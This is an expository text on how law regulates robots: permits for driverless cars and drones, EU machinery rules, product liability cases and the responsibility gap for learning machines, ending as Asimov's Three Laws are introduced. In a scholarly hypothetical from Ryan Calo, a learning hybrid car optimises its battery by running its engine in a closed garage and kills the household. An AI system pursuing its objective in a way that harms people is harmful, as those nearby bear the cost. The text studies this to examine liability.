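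One of their examples was a journey in July 1995 by Dean Pomerleau and Todd Jochem of Carnegie Mellon University. The two men had fitted a Pontiac minivan with a camera, a computer and a motor on the steering wheel. A program called RALPH detected lane markings, road edges and ruts, and steered towards the centre of the lane. It steered for 2,800 of the 2,850 miles from Pittsburgh to San Diego, according to Carnegie Mellon University's *Look, Ma, No Hands* (2015). The researchers took the wheel when the program failed in shadows, in low sun or on newly laid roads without markings. They also worked the throttle and brake throughout, according to *Navlab 5*, from the university's Robotics Institute.

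Murphy and Woods wrote that the team neglected to get all the appropriate permissions and was stopped in Kansas. Jochem remembered the incident differently, writing in Jalopnik's *They Drove Cross-Country In An Autonomous Minivan Without GPS. In 1995* that a state trooper pulled over a BusinessWeek journalist covering the trip, while the van sped past with nobody's hands on the wheel.

Jochem is probably right about who was stopped. He was telling a funny story twenty years later, but he was there, and Murphy and Woods gave no source for their version. His account leaves open whether the team had permission. He recalled getting approval, "I think", from the university's trustees, and did not mention any state authority. But no state yet had a permit designed for self-steering cars, and a person was at the controls throughout, so it is unclear what permission the team lacked.

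Murphy and Woods also made a broader charge that does not depend on this example. They described a culture in some research groups of preferring "forgiveness" to "permission", and feared that it would spread to industry and government. They argued that a single accident could end a branch of research, even if the researchers were not legally to blame. They praised better practice, such as robot competitions that required safe operating areas, emergency plans and safety officers.

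They also accepted much of the researchers' complaint about permits. Road tests of cars like those in the Urban Challenge required "voluminous and tedious" applications, and aviation rules had slowed or stopped many research projects. These delays help explain why researchers skipped permits, but the delays did not make the tests any safer for other people on the road.

### Permits for driverless cars

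Google began testing driverless cars on public roads before any state had a permit for them. Traffic laws assumed that a car had a human driver, and the test cars had one.

Nevada passed the first state law on driverless cars in June 2011, and its detailed rules took effect in March 2012. A company that wanted to test on public roads had to show that its cars had driven at least 10,000 miles autonomously, provide a bond of at least $1 million and keep two people in the car. Google received the first licence in May 2012 after a demonstration drive in Las Vegas. Google had chosen the route, and its engineers had to take control twice during the drive.

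Neither the drive nor the 10,000 miles could show much about the risk of fatal crashes, since Americans then drove about 90 million miles for every road death. The licence was more useful for identifying a responsible company, ensuring that some money was available for victims and letting the state revoke permission.

California introduced its own testing rules in 2014. In November 2015, Korosec (2015) reported that California and the federal road-safety agency, NHTSA, were still working on rules to clarify who was responsible for a driverless car. Google had said it would take responsibility. In its guidelines, NHTSA suggested that states require special licences for the cars' operators.

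That month a motorcycle policeman pulled over one of Google's small test cars for driving too slowly. Some newspapers wrongly reported that he had issued a ticket, or that the car had no driver. The blog post *No, a Google car was not ticketed for going too slow* pointed out that every Google car still carried a safety driver, who was responsible for the car.

Companies later removed the safety driver, which made the state's power to withdraw a permit more important. In October 2023 a human-driven car in San Francisco knocked a pedestrian into the path of a driverless taxi operated by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The taxi hit her and stopped, then dragged her about 20 feet (6 metres) while pulling over. Three weeks later California suspended Cruise's driverless permits with immediate effect, and the state's motor vehicle department accused the company of misrepresenting the safety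 of its technology. Cruise then halted its driverless operations nationwide.

Traffic police also needed a new procedure, because a driverless car has no driver to ticket. A California law passed in 2024 lets them send the manufacturer a notice of noncompliance from July 2026. NHTSA's approach to car design is closer to Europe's approach to machinery. Manufacturers certify that their own vehicles meet federal standards, and the agency can order a recall if it finds a safety defect. Since 2021 it has also required companies to report certain crashes involving automated driving systems.

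### Permission to fly a drone

The permission a drone flight needed depended on its purpose. Under a 2007 FAA policy, hobbyists could follow voluntary guidance from 1981, which recommended flying below 400 feet (about 120 metres) and away from populated areas. A state university that flew the same aircraft for research needed a certificate for that specific operation. A company could apply for an experimental certificate, but this did not allow it to fly for paying customers.

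The purpose of a flight is a poor measure of its danger, because a model aircraft hits the ground just as hard whether a hobbyist or a professor owns it. Distinguishing between hobby and other flights made some practical sense, since hobbyists often flew at established fields and commercial use could have led to far more flights over towns. But the distinction placed the heaviest burden on universities, which were often better able than hobbyists to plan a safe test.

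The policy was also difficult to enforce. In 2011 Raphael Pirker flew a small foam aircraft around the University of Virginia to film an advertisement, and the FAA later proposed a $10,000 fine for reckless flying. A judge dismissed the case in March 2014, ruling that the agency had no binding rule for model aircraft. The National Transportation Safety Board overturned that decision in November, holding that the ban on careless or reckless flying also covered drones, and Pirker settled for $1,100. In 2016 the FAA introduced general rules for drones under 55 pounds (25 kilograms) that let certified pilots make routine commercial or research flights, at low altitude and within sight, without applying for each one.

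### Robots in homes and public places

A household robot needed no licence, and OSHA's protections covered employees but not families. The European machinery directive excluded household appliances only if the law on low-voltage electrical equipment covered them. That law applies to direct-current equipment only from 75 volts, and a Roomba's battery supplies about 14, so the machinery rules could still apply to the robot itself.

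General consumer-product law covered most of the rest. In the United States, a company must tell the Consumer Product Safety Commission within 24 hours of learning of a defect that could create a substantial hazard. The commission usually negotiates a recall, but it can order one after a hearing. The European Union's product safety directive of 2001 required consumer products to be safe and let national authorities withdraw dangerous ones.

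Colin Angle's confidence in existing regulation was therefore partly justified. A recall works well when every unit has the same fault and a replacement part fixes it. But if a robot behaves dangerously only in certain homes, the manufacturer may not notice a pattern until several people have been hurt.

Robots in public places had even less supervision. In July 2016 a security robot weighing about 300 pounds (136 kilograms) knocked over a 16-month-old boy at a shopping centre in Stanford, California. The shopping centre, which had not needed any authority's approval to use its robots, took them out of service. Some states and cities later made rules for delivery robots on pavements. Virginia allowed them from July 2017, with limits of 50 pounds and 10 miles per hour. That December, San Francisco voted to require permits and allow no more than nine robots citywide.

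### Machines that change after sale

A check before sale is less useful if the machine's behaviour changes afterwards. *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2023) addresses this problem for machinery. It replaces the 2006 directive from 20 January 2027, so in December 2026 factory robots still go on sale under the old rules.

The new law keeps the manufacturer's declaration for most machines and adds requirements for those with "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour or logic". The risk assessment must cover foreseeable hazards that could arise if the behaviour develops as the manufacturer intends. The control system must keep the machine within its defined task and movement space, and someone must be able to correct it at any time. Software-based safety systems must record data on their safety decisions, and the records must remain available for a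 year.

The limit on movement is fairly easy to test for a fixed arm. But a mobile robot's permitted space might be a whole warehouse, and the robot could hit someone without leaving it.

The European Parliament's *Regulation on machinery products* lists six categories of product that an independent body must assess, rather than the manufacturer alone. They include safety components that use machine learning and have self-evolving behaviour, and, according to the Law Society of Ireland's *The EU's Machinery Directive is being updated*, machines with such systems built in. Following a harmonised standard no longer exempts the manufacturer from this requirement, as it did under the old Annex IV. The categories cover a self-learning camera system that a robot relies on to avoid people, but not AI that only plans the robot's movements.

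The regulation's list of definitions does not include "self-evolving". The Law Society of Ireland takes the term to cover AI-based safety systems in general. A narrower reading would cover only systems that keep learning in use, so it would leave out a person detector whose training ended before sale. Such a detector can still miss somebody in an unusual posture, so the narrower reading would exempt an important risk from the compulsory outside assessment.

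The same machines would also have come under the high-risk requirements of the AI Act, the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), in force since July 2026, moves those requirements into machinery law to avoid two overlapping sets of rules. The Commission has to write the new provisions, which must apply by 2 August 2028 and cover matters such as data quality, human oversight and reporting serious incidents. Until machinery standards for AI exist, manufacturers can use standards written under the AI Act.

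The commentary *What the Omnibus changed outside the AI Act* describes this as moving the protection, not dropping it. EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026), from a French organisation concerned with occupational risks, is more cautious, noting that the result will depend on what the Commission writes. The immediate effect is likely to be small. The Northern Ireland Department for the Economy's *Published Replacement EU Act Assessment of Impact* (2026) gives the British government's view that relatively few machines currently meet the high-risk threshold.

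The European Union's new machinery law may protect people from household robots less than the old one did. The EU has extended the law's exclusion for household appliances to those covered by its radio equipment law, which applies at any voltage. A robot vacuum cleaner with Wi-Fi would therefore be outside the machinery rules, including those on self-evolving behaviour. It would still have to meet the safety requirements for radio equipment, and since December 2024 general product safety law has required companies to consider, where relevant, how a product learns and changes. The machinery regulation requires an independent body to assess the learned behaviour of safety systems in factories, but neither of these other laws requires this for household robots.

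## Product liability for injuries caused by robots

Product liability, which makes manufacturers and sellers pay for injuries from defective products, applied to nearly every civilian robot of the period, including the household machines that needed no permit.

A person hurt by a robot at home could sue its manufacturer or the shop that sold it, and a bystander could also sue anyone who had used the robot carelessly. A factory worker had fewer choices, because in most American states an employee injured at work received workers' compensation regardless of fault and in exchange lost the right to sue the employer. This compensation was much more certain than a court award, though it might be smaller. The worker could still sue the company that made the machine, so many American robot cases involved manufacturers, even where the employer had altered a guard or neglected training.

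In *Sophisticated Robots*, Hubbard (2014), a law professor at the University of South Carolina, explained how American law applied to robots. Hubbard thought the law already balanced safety against innovation and needed no fundamental change. The details differ between states, so the article relies largely on the Restatement, a summary of the law that the American Law Institute adopted in 1997 and many courts follow.

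### Three kinds of defect

An injured person has to show that the product was defective and that the defect caused the injury. American law recognises three kinds of defect:

- In a manufacturing defect, one unit departs from the manufacturer's own specifications. A robot might leave the factory with three bolts in a joint designed for four.
- In a design defect, the whole product line has a foreseeable danger that a reasonable alternative design would have reduced.
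- In a warning defect, the instructions fail to deal adequately with a foreseeable danger that many users would not know about.

Strict liability does not depend on proving that the defendant was careless. A manufacturer is strictly liable for a missing bolt, even if its quality control was excellent. Design cases are harder to win. The injured person must show that a safer design was feasible when the robot was sold, and that the injuries it prevented would have outweighed its drawbacks, including the price of parts, any loss of usefulness and any new dangers. Courts use much the same comparison to decide whether someone has been careless, so a manufacturer's strict liability for design differs little from liability for carelessness. The shop that sold the robot, however, is liable for a defective design even though it had no part in choosing it, so the injured person can still sue the shop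 if the manufacturer has gone bankrupt.

Designers have to allow for foreseeable misuse. Car doors should stay shut in a crash even when the driver is drunk, and the manufacturer of a household robot likewise has to expect that a toddler might try to ride on it.

A court may count breach of an industry standard such as R15.06 against the manufacturer, and compliance in its favour, but neither decides the case. Breach of a government safety rule, however, generally makes a product defective. Hubbard thought that, in practice, anyone suing over a product that met a recognised standard would have great difficulty convincing a jury.

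### A hypothetical household robot

Hubbard illustrates the design test with a car's shoulder harness. The cost of one harness, multiplied by the number of cars, has to be less than the cost of the injuries the harnesses would prevent. The same calculation works for a robot. The figures below are invented.

Suppose a company sells 100,000 robots that carry laundry and dishes around the house, and leaves out an $8 sensor that would detect a person on the floor. The company could have foreseen that one robot in 5,000 would injure somebody during its working life, at an average cost of $60,000 per injury, and that the sensor would prevent 80 percent of these injuries.

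| Item | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of fitting the sensor | 100,000 × $8 | $800,000 |
| Injuries without the sensor | 100,000 ÷ 5,000 | 20 |
| Injuries the sensor would prevent | 20 × 0.8 | 16 |
| Cost of those injuries | 16 × $60,000 | $960,000 |

The design is defective because the sensor costs less than the injuries it would prevent. Sixteen of the 20 victims can recover money. The other four cannot recover on this ground because the sensor would not have prevented their injuries.

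If the sensor cost $10, the total would be $1 million and the company could lawfully leave the sensor out. The 20 victims would then bear their own losses, although their injuries would be the same. Hubbard acknowledges that the test leaves innocent people to pay for accidents that were too expensive to prevent.

The result also depends on the robot's other safety features. If it already had a bumper that prevented 10 of the 20 injuries, the $8 sensor would prevent only six more, worth $360,000, and the company would not have to add it. If the sensor made the robot stop at every rug, the jury would also have to put a price on the lost usefulness.

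A danger counts only if the company could have foreseen it at the time of sale. If the company had reasonably expected five injuries, the sensor would have seemed worth only $240,000, and 15 unexpected accidents would not make the design defective in retrospect. The manufacturer of a new kind of robot has few accidents to learn from, so the two sides could reasonably disagree about the expected number of injuries more than any other figure.

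A victim with a good case also has to find a lawyer. American claimants usually pay their lawyers a share of any award, and the lawyer pays upfront for the engineering experts that most design cases require. Suppose a lawyer takes a third of the award, and a case costs $150,000 in time and fees and has a 40 percent chance of success. To break even, the lawyer needs a successful case to bring an award of about $1.1 million. Someone with a $60,000 injury would probably not find a lawyer, because even certain victory would bring the lawyer only $20,000. Product liability therefore puts less pressure on the makers of robots that cause many small injuries than the design test suggests.

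### The European directive of 1985

The European Community adopted a common rule in Directive 85/374/EEC. The injured person had to prove the damage, the defect and the causal link between them, but not that the producer was careless. The company that imported a product into the Community counted as its producer. Claims normally expired ten years after the product went into circulation.

Under the directive, a product was defective if it did not provide the safety that a person was "entitled to expect". Courts had to consider how the producer had presented the product, how people could reasonably be expected to use it, and when it went into circulation. A better model introduced later did not by itself make the older one defective.

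This test did not explicitly include the cost of an alternative design. A parent suing over the hypothetical robot could simply argue that people are entitled to expect a household machine not to run over a crawling child. The difference from American law was smaller in practice, because some European courts considered cost anyway. In a 2009 case about airbags that had inflated without a crash, Germany's Federal Court of Justice asked whether a safer design had been technically possible and reasonable to require, and took production costs into account.

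The producer was also not liable if nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific and technical knowledge available when the product went into circulation. Member states could exclude this defence, and Finland and Luxembourg did so for all products.

Courts interpreted the defence narrowly. In 1997 the European Court of Justice held that the relevant knowledge was the most advanced accessible knowledge, regardless of what the particular company knew. In 2001 the High Court in London, ruling on claims by patients who had caught hepatitis C from blood transfusions, held that the defence did not cover a known risk, even if nobody could tell which bags of blood were infected. By that reasoning, a manufacturer that knows its robot's camera system occasionally misses people could not escape liability merely because it could not predict when.

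In a 2015 case about pacemakers and implanted defibrillators, the European Court of Justice ruled that if a group of devices had an abnormal risk of failure, a court could treat every device in the group as defective without proof that the individual patient's device was faulty. The court based its ruling on how much these patients depend on their implants, so the ruling would help people injured by surgical robots more readily than owners of robot vacuum cleaners.

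### Robert Williams and the $10 million verdict

Robert Williams died at a Ford plant in 1979. According to Judge Sullivan (1987), writing for the Michigan Court of Appeals in *Williams v. Litton Systems, Inc*, Williams went into the third level of an automated storage area on 26 January to investigate a malfunction, and a transfer vehicle struck him from behind and crushed him. Popular accounts often involve a robot arm instead. According to the Computer History Museum's *What Happened on January 25th*, the arm hit Williams in the head while he was fetching a part.

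Williams's estate sued Litton, which had designed and built the system. The estate claimed that Litton had designed it negligently, failed to warn Williams of foreseeable dangers, and breached its warranties, including the one implied by law in a sale that a product is reasonably fit for its purpose. The family said the machine had no safety mechanisms, not even a warning noise. After two and a half hours, the jury found Litton liable for negligence and breach of the implied warranty, and awarded $10 million.

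Litton settled with the family for less than the full $10 million, without admitting that it had been negligent or that the verdict was right. It then tried to recover the money from Ford, arguing that Ford had promised to train its employees and to keep them out of the storage area unless the lockout system was on.

The Michigan Supreme Court refused to make Ford reimburse Litton. Justice Levin (1989), in *Williams v. Litton Systems, Inc*, held that Ford's promises about training and lockout were not a promise to pay Litton's damages. Workers' compensation law protected Ford from sharing the cost unless it had expressly agreed to. No court decided whether Litton's account of the training and lockout was true. If it was, Ford contributed nothing to the settlement even though it was in the best position to keep Williams out of danger. A manufacturer could avoid this in future by putting an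 express repayment clause in its contract, if the customer agreed to it.

### Jones v. W + M Automation

In 1995, Thomas Jones, a tool setter at a General Motors plant in Tonawanda, New York, went behind a safety fence while an automated loading system was running. The system's gripper arms hit him in the head and pinned him against a pedestal, seriously injuring him.

The system dated from 1986. According to the New York Appellate Division's *Jones v. W + M Automation, Inc* (2006), it originally had interlocked gates that prevented anyone from entering while it was operating. GM later installed a sliding gate without an interlock, and Jones presumably entered through it. Investigators found that GM had broken OSHA rules by installing this gate and by letting employees work inside the fence while the system was running, and GM was fined.

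To win against the system's suppliers, Jones and his co-plaintiff had to show that the system was not reasonably safe when it was designed and installed. The suppliers produced expert evidence that it had met GM's specifications and was safe until GM changed it. The plaintiffs' expert replied that it breached the robot industry's standards, but the court held that those standards did not apply to the system and that the design met them anyway. The court also rejected the failure-to-warn claim, because the danger of moving machinery was obvious. It dismissed the claims against the suppliers without a trial.

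The decision is reasonable with regard to the suppliers, because they had provided the interlocks that GM bypassed. But it shows that product liability can do little about changes an employer makes years after a sale. OSHA fined GM for its conduct, but the fine did not compensate Jones.

### Mracek v. Bryn Mawr Hospital

Roland Mracek had his prostate removed in Pennsylvania on 9 June 2005. His surgeon had planned to use a da Vinci robot, but it began displaying error messages partway through the operation. The surgical team restarted it several times, and a company representative came to help, but they could not get it working. About 45 minutes after giving up on the robot, the team had ordinary keyhole equipment ready to finish the operation. Mracek was back in hospital a week later with heavy bleeding. He also reported lasting pain and erectile dysfunction, which he had not had before.

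To win his suit against the manufacturer, Intuitive Surgical, Mracek had to prove that the robot was defective, that the defect existed when the robot left the company's control, and that the defect caused his injuries. Pennsylvania law let him rely on circumstantial evidence under the malfunction theory, which allows a jury to infer a defect if the product malfunctioned and the injured person rules out abnormal use and other reasonable explanations.

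In *Mracek v. Bryn Mawr Hospital*, Judge Kelly (2009) decided that the error messages were not enough to prove that the surgical robot was defective. A court in an earlier case had let jurors decide without an expert whether a chicken-cutting machine needed a guard over its exposed blades, but the robot was too complex for jurors to assess that way, and Mracek, the patient, had no expert report on it. He also had no medical evidence that the malfunction had caused his condition. His surgeon had told him that using the robot would minimise the risk of erectile dysfunction, which implies that the risk existed anyway.

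The appeal court upheld the decision. Judge Barry (2010), in *Mracek v. Bryn Mawr Hospital*, relied mainly on the lack of evidence that the malfunction had caused the injuries. This was the stronger ground. Few people would doubt that a robot that shuts down repeatedly during surgery has something wrong with it, even if they cannot say what. But neither of Mracek's doctors had said in the records whether he would have been healthier if the robot had worked, which is a medical question.

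### What the failed cases show

Hubbard found that workers' suits against makers of industrial robots had generally failed, and suggested that this was partly because safe design is easy in the controlled setting of a factory. This may be true of the suppliers in the Jones case. But a claim can also fail because an expert was unavailable or too expensive, so a low success rate is weak evidence that the robots were safe.

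In a later Michigan case, a robot struck Wanda Holbrook in the head and killed her while she was inspecting a faulty section of machinery. Her widower sued the companies that had made and installed the equipment. According to Khoury's *Robot Makers Sued After Robot Kills Michigan Worker*, he argued that the accident itself proved a design defect, because the robot should not have been able to reach the area where she was. This argument is more persuasive than it was in Mracek's case, since nobody doubted that the blow had killed her, but a court could still ask who had last changed the safety system.

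By October 2013 Intuitive Surgical faced about fifty product liability suits over its da Vinci surgical robot, several of which concerned training. In one, over a prostate operation in Washington State, the judge allowed a claim that the company had trained the surgeon inadequately, but the jury found for the company. In 2017 the state's Supreme Court ordered a new trial because the judge should have told the jury that Intuitive also had a duty to warn the hospital that bought the robot. The ruling partly made up for the FDA's lack of control over who used the robot.

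### Matthias's responsibility gap

The machines in these cases did not learn. In 2004 the philosopher Andreas Matthias argued, in a paper called *The responsibility gap*, that machines that do would leave nobody who could fairly answer for some of their actions. The argument has five steps:

1. It is fair to hold people responsible for a machine's behaviour only if they can know how it will behave and can control it.
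2. With an ordinary machine, somebody meets this condition. The manufacturer fixes how the machine works and describes it in a manual, and an operator who ignores the manual takes over the responsibility.
3. A learning machine can change the rules it acts on while it is in use, in response to experiences that the manufacturer did not choose. If it uses a neural network, people may also be unable to read those rules.
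4. Neither the manufacturer nor the operator can then sufficiently predict or control what it does.
5. It is therefore unfair to hold either of them responsible, and the machine cannot take responsibility itself.

Matthias thought society could either stop using such machines, which he considered unrealistic, or face a gap that traditional ideas of responsibility could not close. Robert Sparrow made a related argument about autonomous weapons in 2007.

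Manufacturers keep more control over robots that learn than it may seem. Many robots stop learning before they go on sale, so their manufacturers can test the finished system even if they cannot explain how it works. A robot that continues to learn at home is harder to test, but the manufacturer still decides whether it can do so, how fast it can move and what it can never do. The manufacturer may be unable to predict a particular mistake but can still know that the robot will make some.

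The premise that people are responsible only for what they control is more plausible for blame than for compensation. The law already makes people pay for things they did not control. A shop pays for a bad design it never saw, and an employer pays for a delivery driver's carelessness even if it trained the driver well. A court could make a robot's manufacturer pay on the same basis without accusing it of wrongdoing, but only if the law imposes strict liability in such a case. The American test for design defects mostly does not.

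### Harm that nobody foresaw

The American law professor Ryan Calo raised a more specific legal problem in a 2015 article, *Robotics and the Lessons of Cyberlaw*. Negligence and product liability usually require the kind of harm to be foreseeable, even if the exact accident is not. Calo imagined a hybrid car that experiments with ways to run more efficiently and learns that it does better when it starts the day with a full battery. One night the owner forgets to plug it in, so the car runs its petrol engine in the garage to recharge, and the fumes kill the people in the house. The manufacturer had expected that the car might crash, but had never considered that it might poison someone.

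Whether the manufacturer would escape liability is debatable, because everyone knows that engines are dangerous in closed garages, and a rule preventing the car from starting its engine while parked indoors might be a cheap alternative design. The example still shows why a test based on foresight is hard to apply to a learning machine, because the designers may know every danger of the engine and still fail to predict that the machine will learn to start it. The family would have had an easier case under the 1985 European directive, because people are plainly entitled to expect that a parked car will not start itself and poison them.

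### The lawyers' replies

Peter Asaro, a philosopher at the New School in New York, initially thought existing law would be adequate. In *Legal Issues with Robots*, a 2013 article in Communications of the ACM, he said of product liability that "For the most part, it applies to these systems as it always has". He expected courts to settle hard cases as they arose, such as when a driver overrides a self-driving car because it appears to be doing something unsafe, and then crashes. He also noted that uncertainty about liability was making companies nervous, and that Google in particular was seeking legal limits on its liability.

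Three years later, Asaro (2016), in *The Liability Problem for Autonomous Artificial Agents*, called traditional approaches inadequate for machines that learn and act by themselves, because such machines can behave in ways that nobody could feasibly foresee and can cause harm by themselves without being legal persons whom a court could hold liable. When someone uses a hammer as a weapon, by comparison, the user is normally to blame. Asaro thought the law could handle unpredictability alone by holding liable whoever had introduced it. This answers much of Matthias's argument, at least where money is concerned.

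The two views are compatible if the earlier one covers the robots of 2013 and the later one covers robots that keep learning after sale. In *Killers, fridges, and slaves* (2011), the Italian legal philosopher Ugo Pagallo similarly argued that lawyers largely agreed about who was liable for the robots then in use, but that some acts of robots should become a new source of liability for the people behind them. His comparison with slaves comes from Roman law, under which a master could give a slave a fund to trade with, and people who dealt with the slave could usually claim only up to the value of that fund. Pagallo suggested that a robot might have a similar fund. This could work for a robot that trades, but a claim for a serious spinal injury would quickly exhaust a modest fund.

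Hubbard accepted that learning machines could create "virtually insurmountable proof problems". For example, it may be impossible to find out why two cars collided if they learn from experience and communicate with each other and with the road. Hubbard nonetheless argued that existing rules still apply. The injured person must produce an expert to show that allowing the car to learn in this way failed the cost-benefit test and caused the accident. Claimants who cannot prove this lose, as claimants without proof have for centuries.

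This answer is consistent and lets a court decide the case, but it leaves the injured person without compensation, which is much of what worried the people who wrote about a gap. Fault would also be easier to prove against a careless human driver, because jurors know how people should drive. A safer fleet of cars could therefore leave some victims worse off. Hubbard recognised that, as cars took over from drivers, people with minor injuries could lose claims they would have won before, because product cases are so expensive.

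A programmer's mistake in turning a correct plan into code resembles a manufacturing defect, for which the manufacturer is strictly liable. Hubbard preferred to treat it as a design defect, because the same code is in every car and a flow chart is less exact than a blueprint. The injured person would then have to show that a reasonable programmer could have avoided the error at the time. A corrected version released after the accident would show that a fix was possible, but not necessarily that anyone should have found the fault earlier among some 100 million lines of code.

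A manufacturer whose car was safer overall than a human driver would still be liable for an injury that a reasonable alternative design would have prevented. Without this rule, a company whose cars were only slightly safer than human drivers would have no legal incentive to improve them.

### Borrowed rules

Some writers proposed treating a robot as an employee, a child or an animal, because the law already holds people responsible for these in various ways. Singer, for example, compared responsibility for a military robot to a dog owner's responsibility for the dog.

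Comparing robots to children, animals or employees is less helpful in deciding liability than it may seem. Parents in the United States are usually liable only if they supervise a child carelessly. The owner of an ordinary pet generally has the same duty of care, but the keeper of a tiger is strictly liable. Applying these rules to robots would therefore require deciding whether a robot is more like a dog or a tiger, and Asaro asked how anyone could be sure that a learning machine was tame and would stay that way. An employer is liable for an employee's wrongs without being at fault, but Hubbard thought that the reasons for this rule depended on human abilities that no robot was likely to have soon.

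American courts also impose strict liability for abnormally dangerous activities, such as blasting. The activity must be uncommon and remain highly dangerous even when everyone is careful. An experimental driverless car might have qualified, but the rule is less likely to apply as driverless cars become common.

### Insurance and immunity

Other writers wanted to compensate victims without having to find a defect. One proposal would have made manufacturers pay for every accident caused by a driverless car. Another would have required them to finance a fund for victims in exchange for protection from lawsuits, as in the American scheme for injuries from childhood vaccines. Hubbard objected that the proposals did not define which accidents they covered. A driverless car might be involved in a crash because another driver was drunk or the road was icy. Making the manufacturer pay for all such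 crashes could discourage a technology that made crashes less frequent.

If lawmakers wanted to pay victims regardless of fault, Hubbard preferred insurance that paid them directly without trying to find a wrongdoer. Britain later adopted a compromise in its Automated and Electric Vehicles Act 2018, under which the insurer of a self-driving car pays the victim first and can then try to recover the money from the manufacturer. The victim no longer has to prove a software defect. That task falls to the insurer, which has experts and a reason to look for one. The scheme covers only vehicles that the government has listed as able to drive themselves safely.

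This approach suits road vehicles, since most owners already have to buy insurance, but it does not suit household robots. Insurers need some record of accidents to set a price, and a new kind of robot has none, so cover may be expensive or unavailable. In 2017 the European Parliament asked the Commission to consider compulsory insurance for some robots, with a fund for accidents that no policy covered. The Commission did not propose such a scheme for robots in general.

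In *Open Robotics* (2011), Calo argued that robots would develop faster if anyone could write software for them or add parts to them, as with personal computers. Such an open robot has no fixed purpose, so its manufacturer cannot test everything that people will make it do, and unlike a personal computer, it can physically injure someone. Calo feared that the risk of lawsuits would lead manufacturers to sell only closed robots with limited functions. He proposed making manufacturers immune from claims over what users did with open robots, and suggested that owners might have to carry insurance. American law already gave websites and gun manufacturers similar protection from some claims over what their users did.

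The lawyer Diana Cooper suggested using licences instead. Buyers of an open robot or component would agree not to use it for specified harmful purposes, and to cover the supplier's losses if they did. The Communications of the ACM article attributes a version of this idea to both Cooper and Calo. A licence can shift costs between a supplier and a hobbyist, but the hobbyist may be unable to pay, and an injured neighbour has not agreed to the licence.

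Hubbard argued that if only the manufacturer were immune, owners would face the cost of injuries and might not buy the robot. If owners were immune too, victims would bear the cost so that others could have better robots. Hubbard added that laws giving an industry broad immunity usually regulate its safety and compensate victims in another way, while the proposals for robots generally did neither. This criticism applies less to Calo's idea than to general immunity, because his covered only what users did and might have come with insurance. It would still be difficult to apply when an accident resulted partly from a user's program and partly from weak brakes.

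The case for immunity also depended on liability holding robots back. Hubbard thought it was not doing so, and pointed out that lifts, computerised cars and the da Vinci surgical robot had all flourished despite lawsuits. These examples are decent evidence that liability did not stop large companies, but they don't show how many small companies, Calo's main concern, abandoned a robot before selling it. Asaro similarly worried that strict liability would favour firms with enough capital to absorb the risk and would discourage hobbyists and open-source developers.

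### The new European directive

The European Union has since chosen to expand liability through Directive (EU) 2024/2853, which covers products placed on the market or put into service after 9 December 2026. Robots already on the market by then remain under the 1985 directive.

The new directive expressly makes software a product, whether it is part of a robot or sold separately. When a court decides how safe people are entitled to expect a product to be, it must consider the effect of the product's ability to keep learning. The preamble adds that a manufacturer whose product can develop unexpected behaviour should remain liable for the harm this causes. This is close to a direct answer to Matthias, because it holds the manufacturer responsible for harm that follows from its choice to sell a machine that learns.

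Under the old directive, a producer could avoid liability by showing that the defect probably did not exist when the product went into circulation. A manufacturer can no longer use this defence if the defect comes from software, an update or a missing safety update within its control. The defence for undiscoverable defects remains, though member states have some power to restrict it.

The rules on proof also change. A court can order a company to disclose relevant evidence. It must presume that the product was defective if the company fails to do so, or if the product obviously malfunctioned in normal use. If technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, the injured person may need to show only that a defect, or its link to the injury, is likely. The company can try to rebut any of these presumptions.

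Mracek would have found it much easier to prove a defect under these rules. He might still have lost on causation, because erectile dysfunction is a common result of prostate surgery even when the equipment works properly.

The directive gives open-source developers some of the protection Calo wanted by exempting free and open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity. A company that builds such software into a robot is still liable for the robot. Anyone who substantially modifies a product outside the original manufacturer's control, and puts it on the market or into service, takes on the liability of a manufacturer. The directive also helps owners of household robots, whom the new machinery regulation may leave less protected before any injury occurs.

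In 2022 the Commission proposed a companion directive on AI liability for claims based on fault, such as those against a business that used an AI system carelessly. The directive would have let courts order disclosure of evidence about high-risk systems and, in some cases, presume that the defendant's fault had caused the system's harmful output. The Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement, and it did so later that year. Someone injured by a hospital's careless use of a robot therefore still has to rely on national law to sue the hospital.

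### Verdicts on driver assistance

In the United States, juries have begun to decide cases about cars that partly drive themselves, and Tesla won the early ones. In April 2023 a Los Angeles jury rejected a claim by a driver whose car had hit a kerb while its Autopilot system was steering. That October, a jury in Riverside, California, found no manufacturing defect in a Tesla that had left a highway and hit a tree, killing its driver. Tesla argued in both cases that the human driver was responsible.

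A Miami case ended differently in August 2025. Six years earlier, a Tesla on Autopilot had driven through a junction in Key Largo, Florida, and hit a parked vehicle, killing Naibel Benavides Leon, who was standing beside it, and badly injuring Dillon Angulo. The driver was reaching for his dropped phone with his foot on the accelerator. The plaintiffs argued that Tesla should not have let Autopilot operate on a road it was not designed for, and had failed to warn drivers properly about the system's limits.

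The jury put the victims' losses at $129 million and Tesla's share of the fault at 33 percent, so the company owed about $43 million in compensation. The jury also awarded $200 million in punitive damages, for a total of about $243 million. Tesla said it would appeal, arguing that the driver alone was to blame.

The jury applied the ordinary rules on design and warnings, without needing a new theory of machine responsibility, and divided the fault between a careless driver and the company that had sold him the system. This supports Asaro's original view that existing law could handle many of these cases, and Hubbard's prediction that liability would move from drivers towards manufacturers. But the plaintiffs were in a better position than most people injured by robots. Their losses were large enough to justify the cost of years of litigation, and their expert recovered the car's crash data,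 which Tesla had said it could not find.

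## Asimov's Three Laws as a proposed safeguard

Product liability acts on the companies that make and sell robots. The Three Laws of Robotics, which Isaac Asimov devised for his science-fiction stories, would act on the robot's own decisions. In the stories, engineers build the laws so deeply into every robot's brain that it cannot choose to break them:

- Under the First Law, a robot may not injure people, or let them come to harm by doing nothing.
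- Under the Second Law, it must obey people's orders, unless an order conflicts with the First Law.
- Under the Third Law, it must protect itself, unless this conflicts with the First or Second Law.

Clarke (1993), in *Asimov's Laws of Robotics*, dates the Three Laws to 1940, when Asimov worked them out with the editor John W. Campbell. In 1985 Asimov added a Zeroth Law, which outranks the other three. It forbids a robot to harm humanity or, through inaction, to let humanity come to harm, so a robot could injure one person to save everybody else.

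### How two laws trapped a robot

"Runaround", published in March 1942, was the first story to state all three laws, and its plot depends on the laws going wrong. On Mercury in 2015, two men need selenium to keep their life-support system running, and one of them sends a robot called Speedy to fetch some from a nearby pool. Speedy doesn't come back, and they find it running in a huge circle around the pool.

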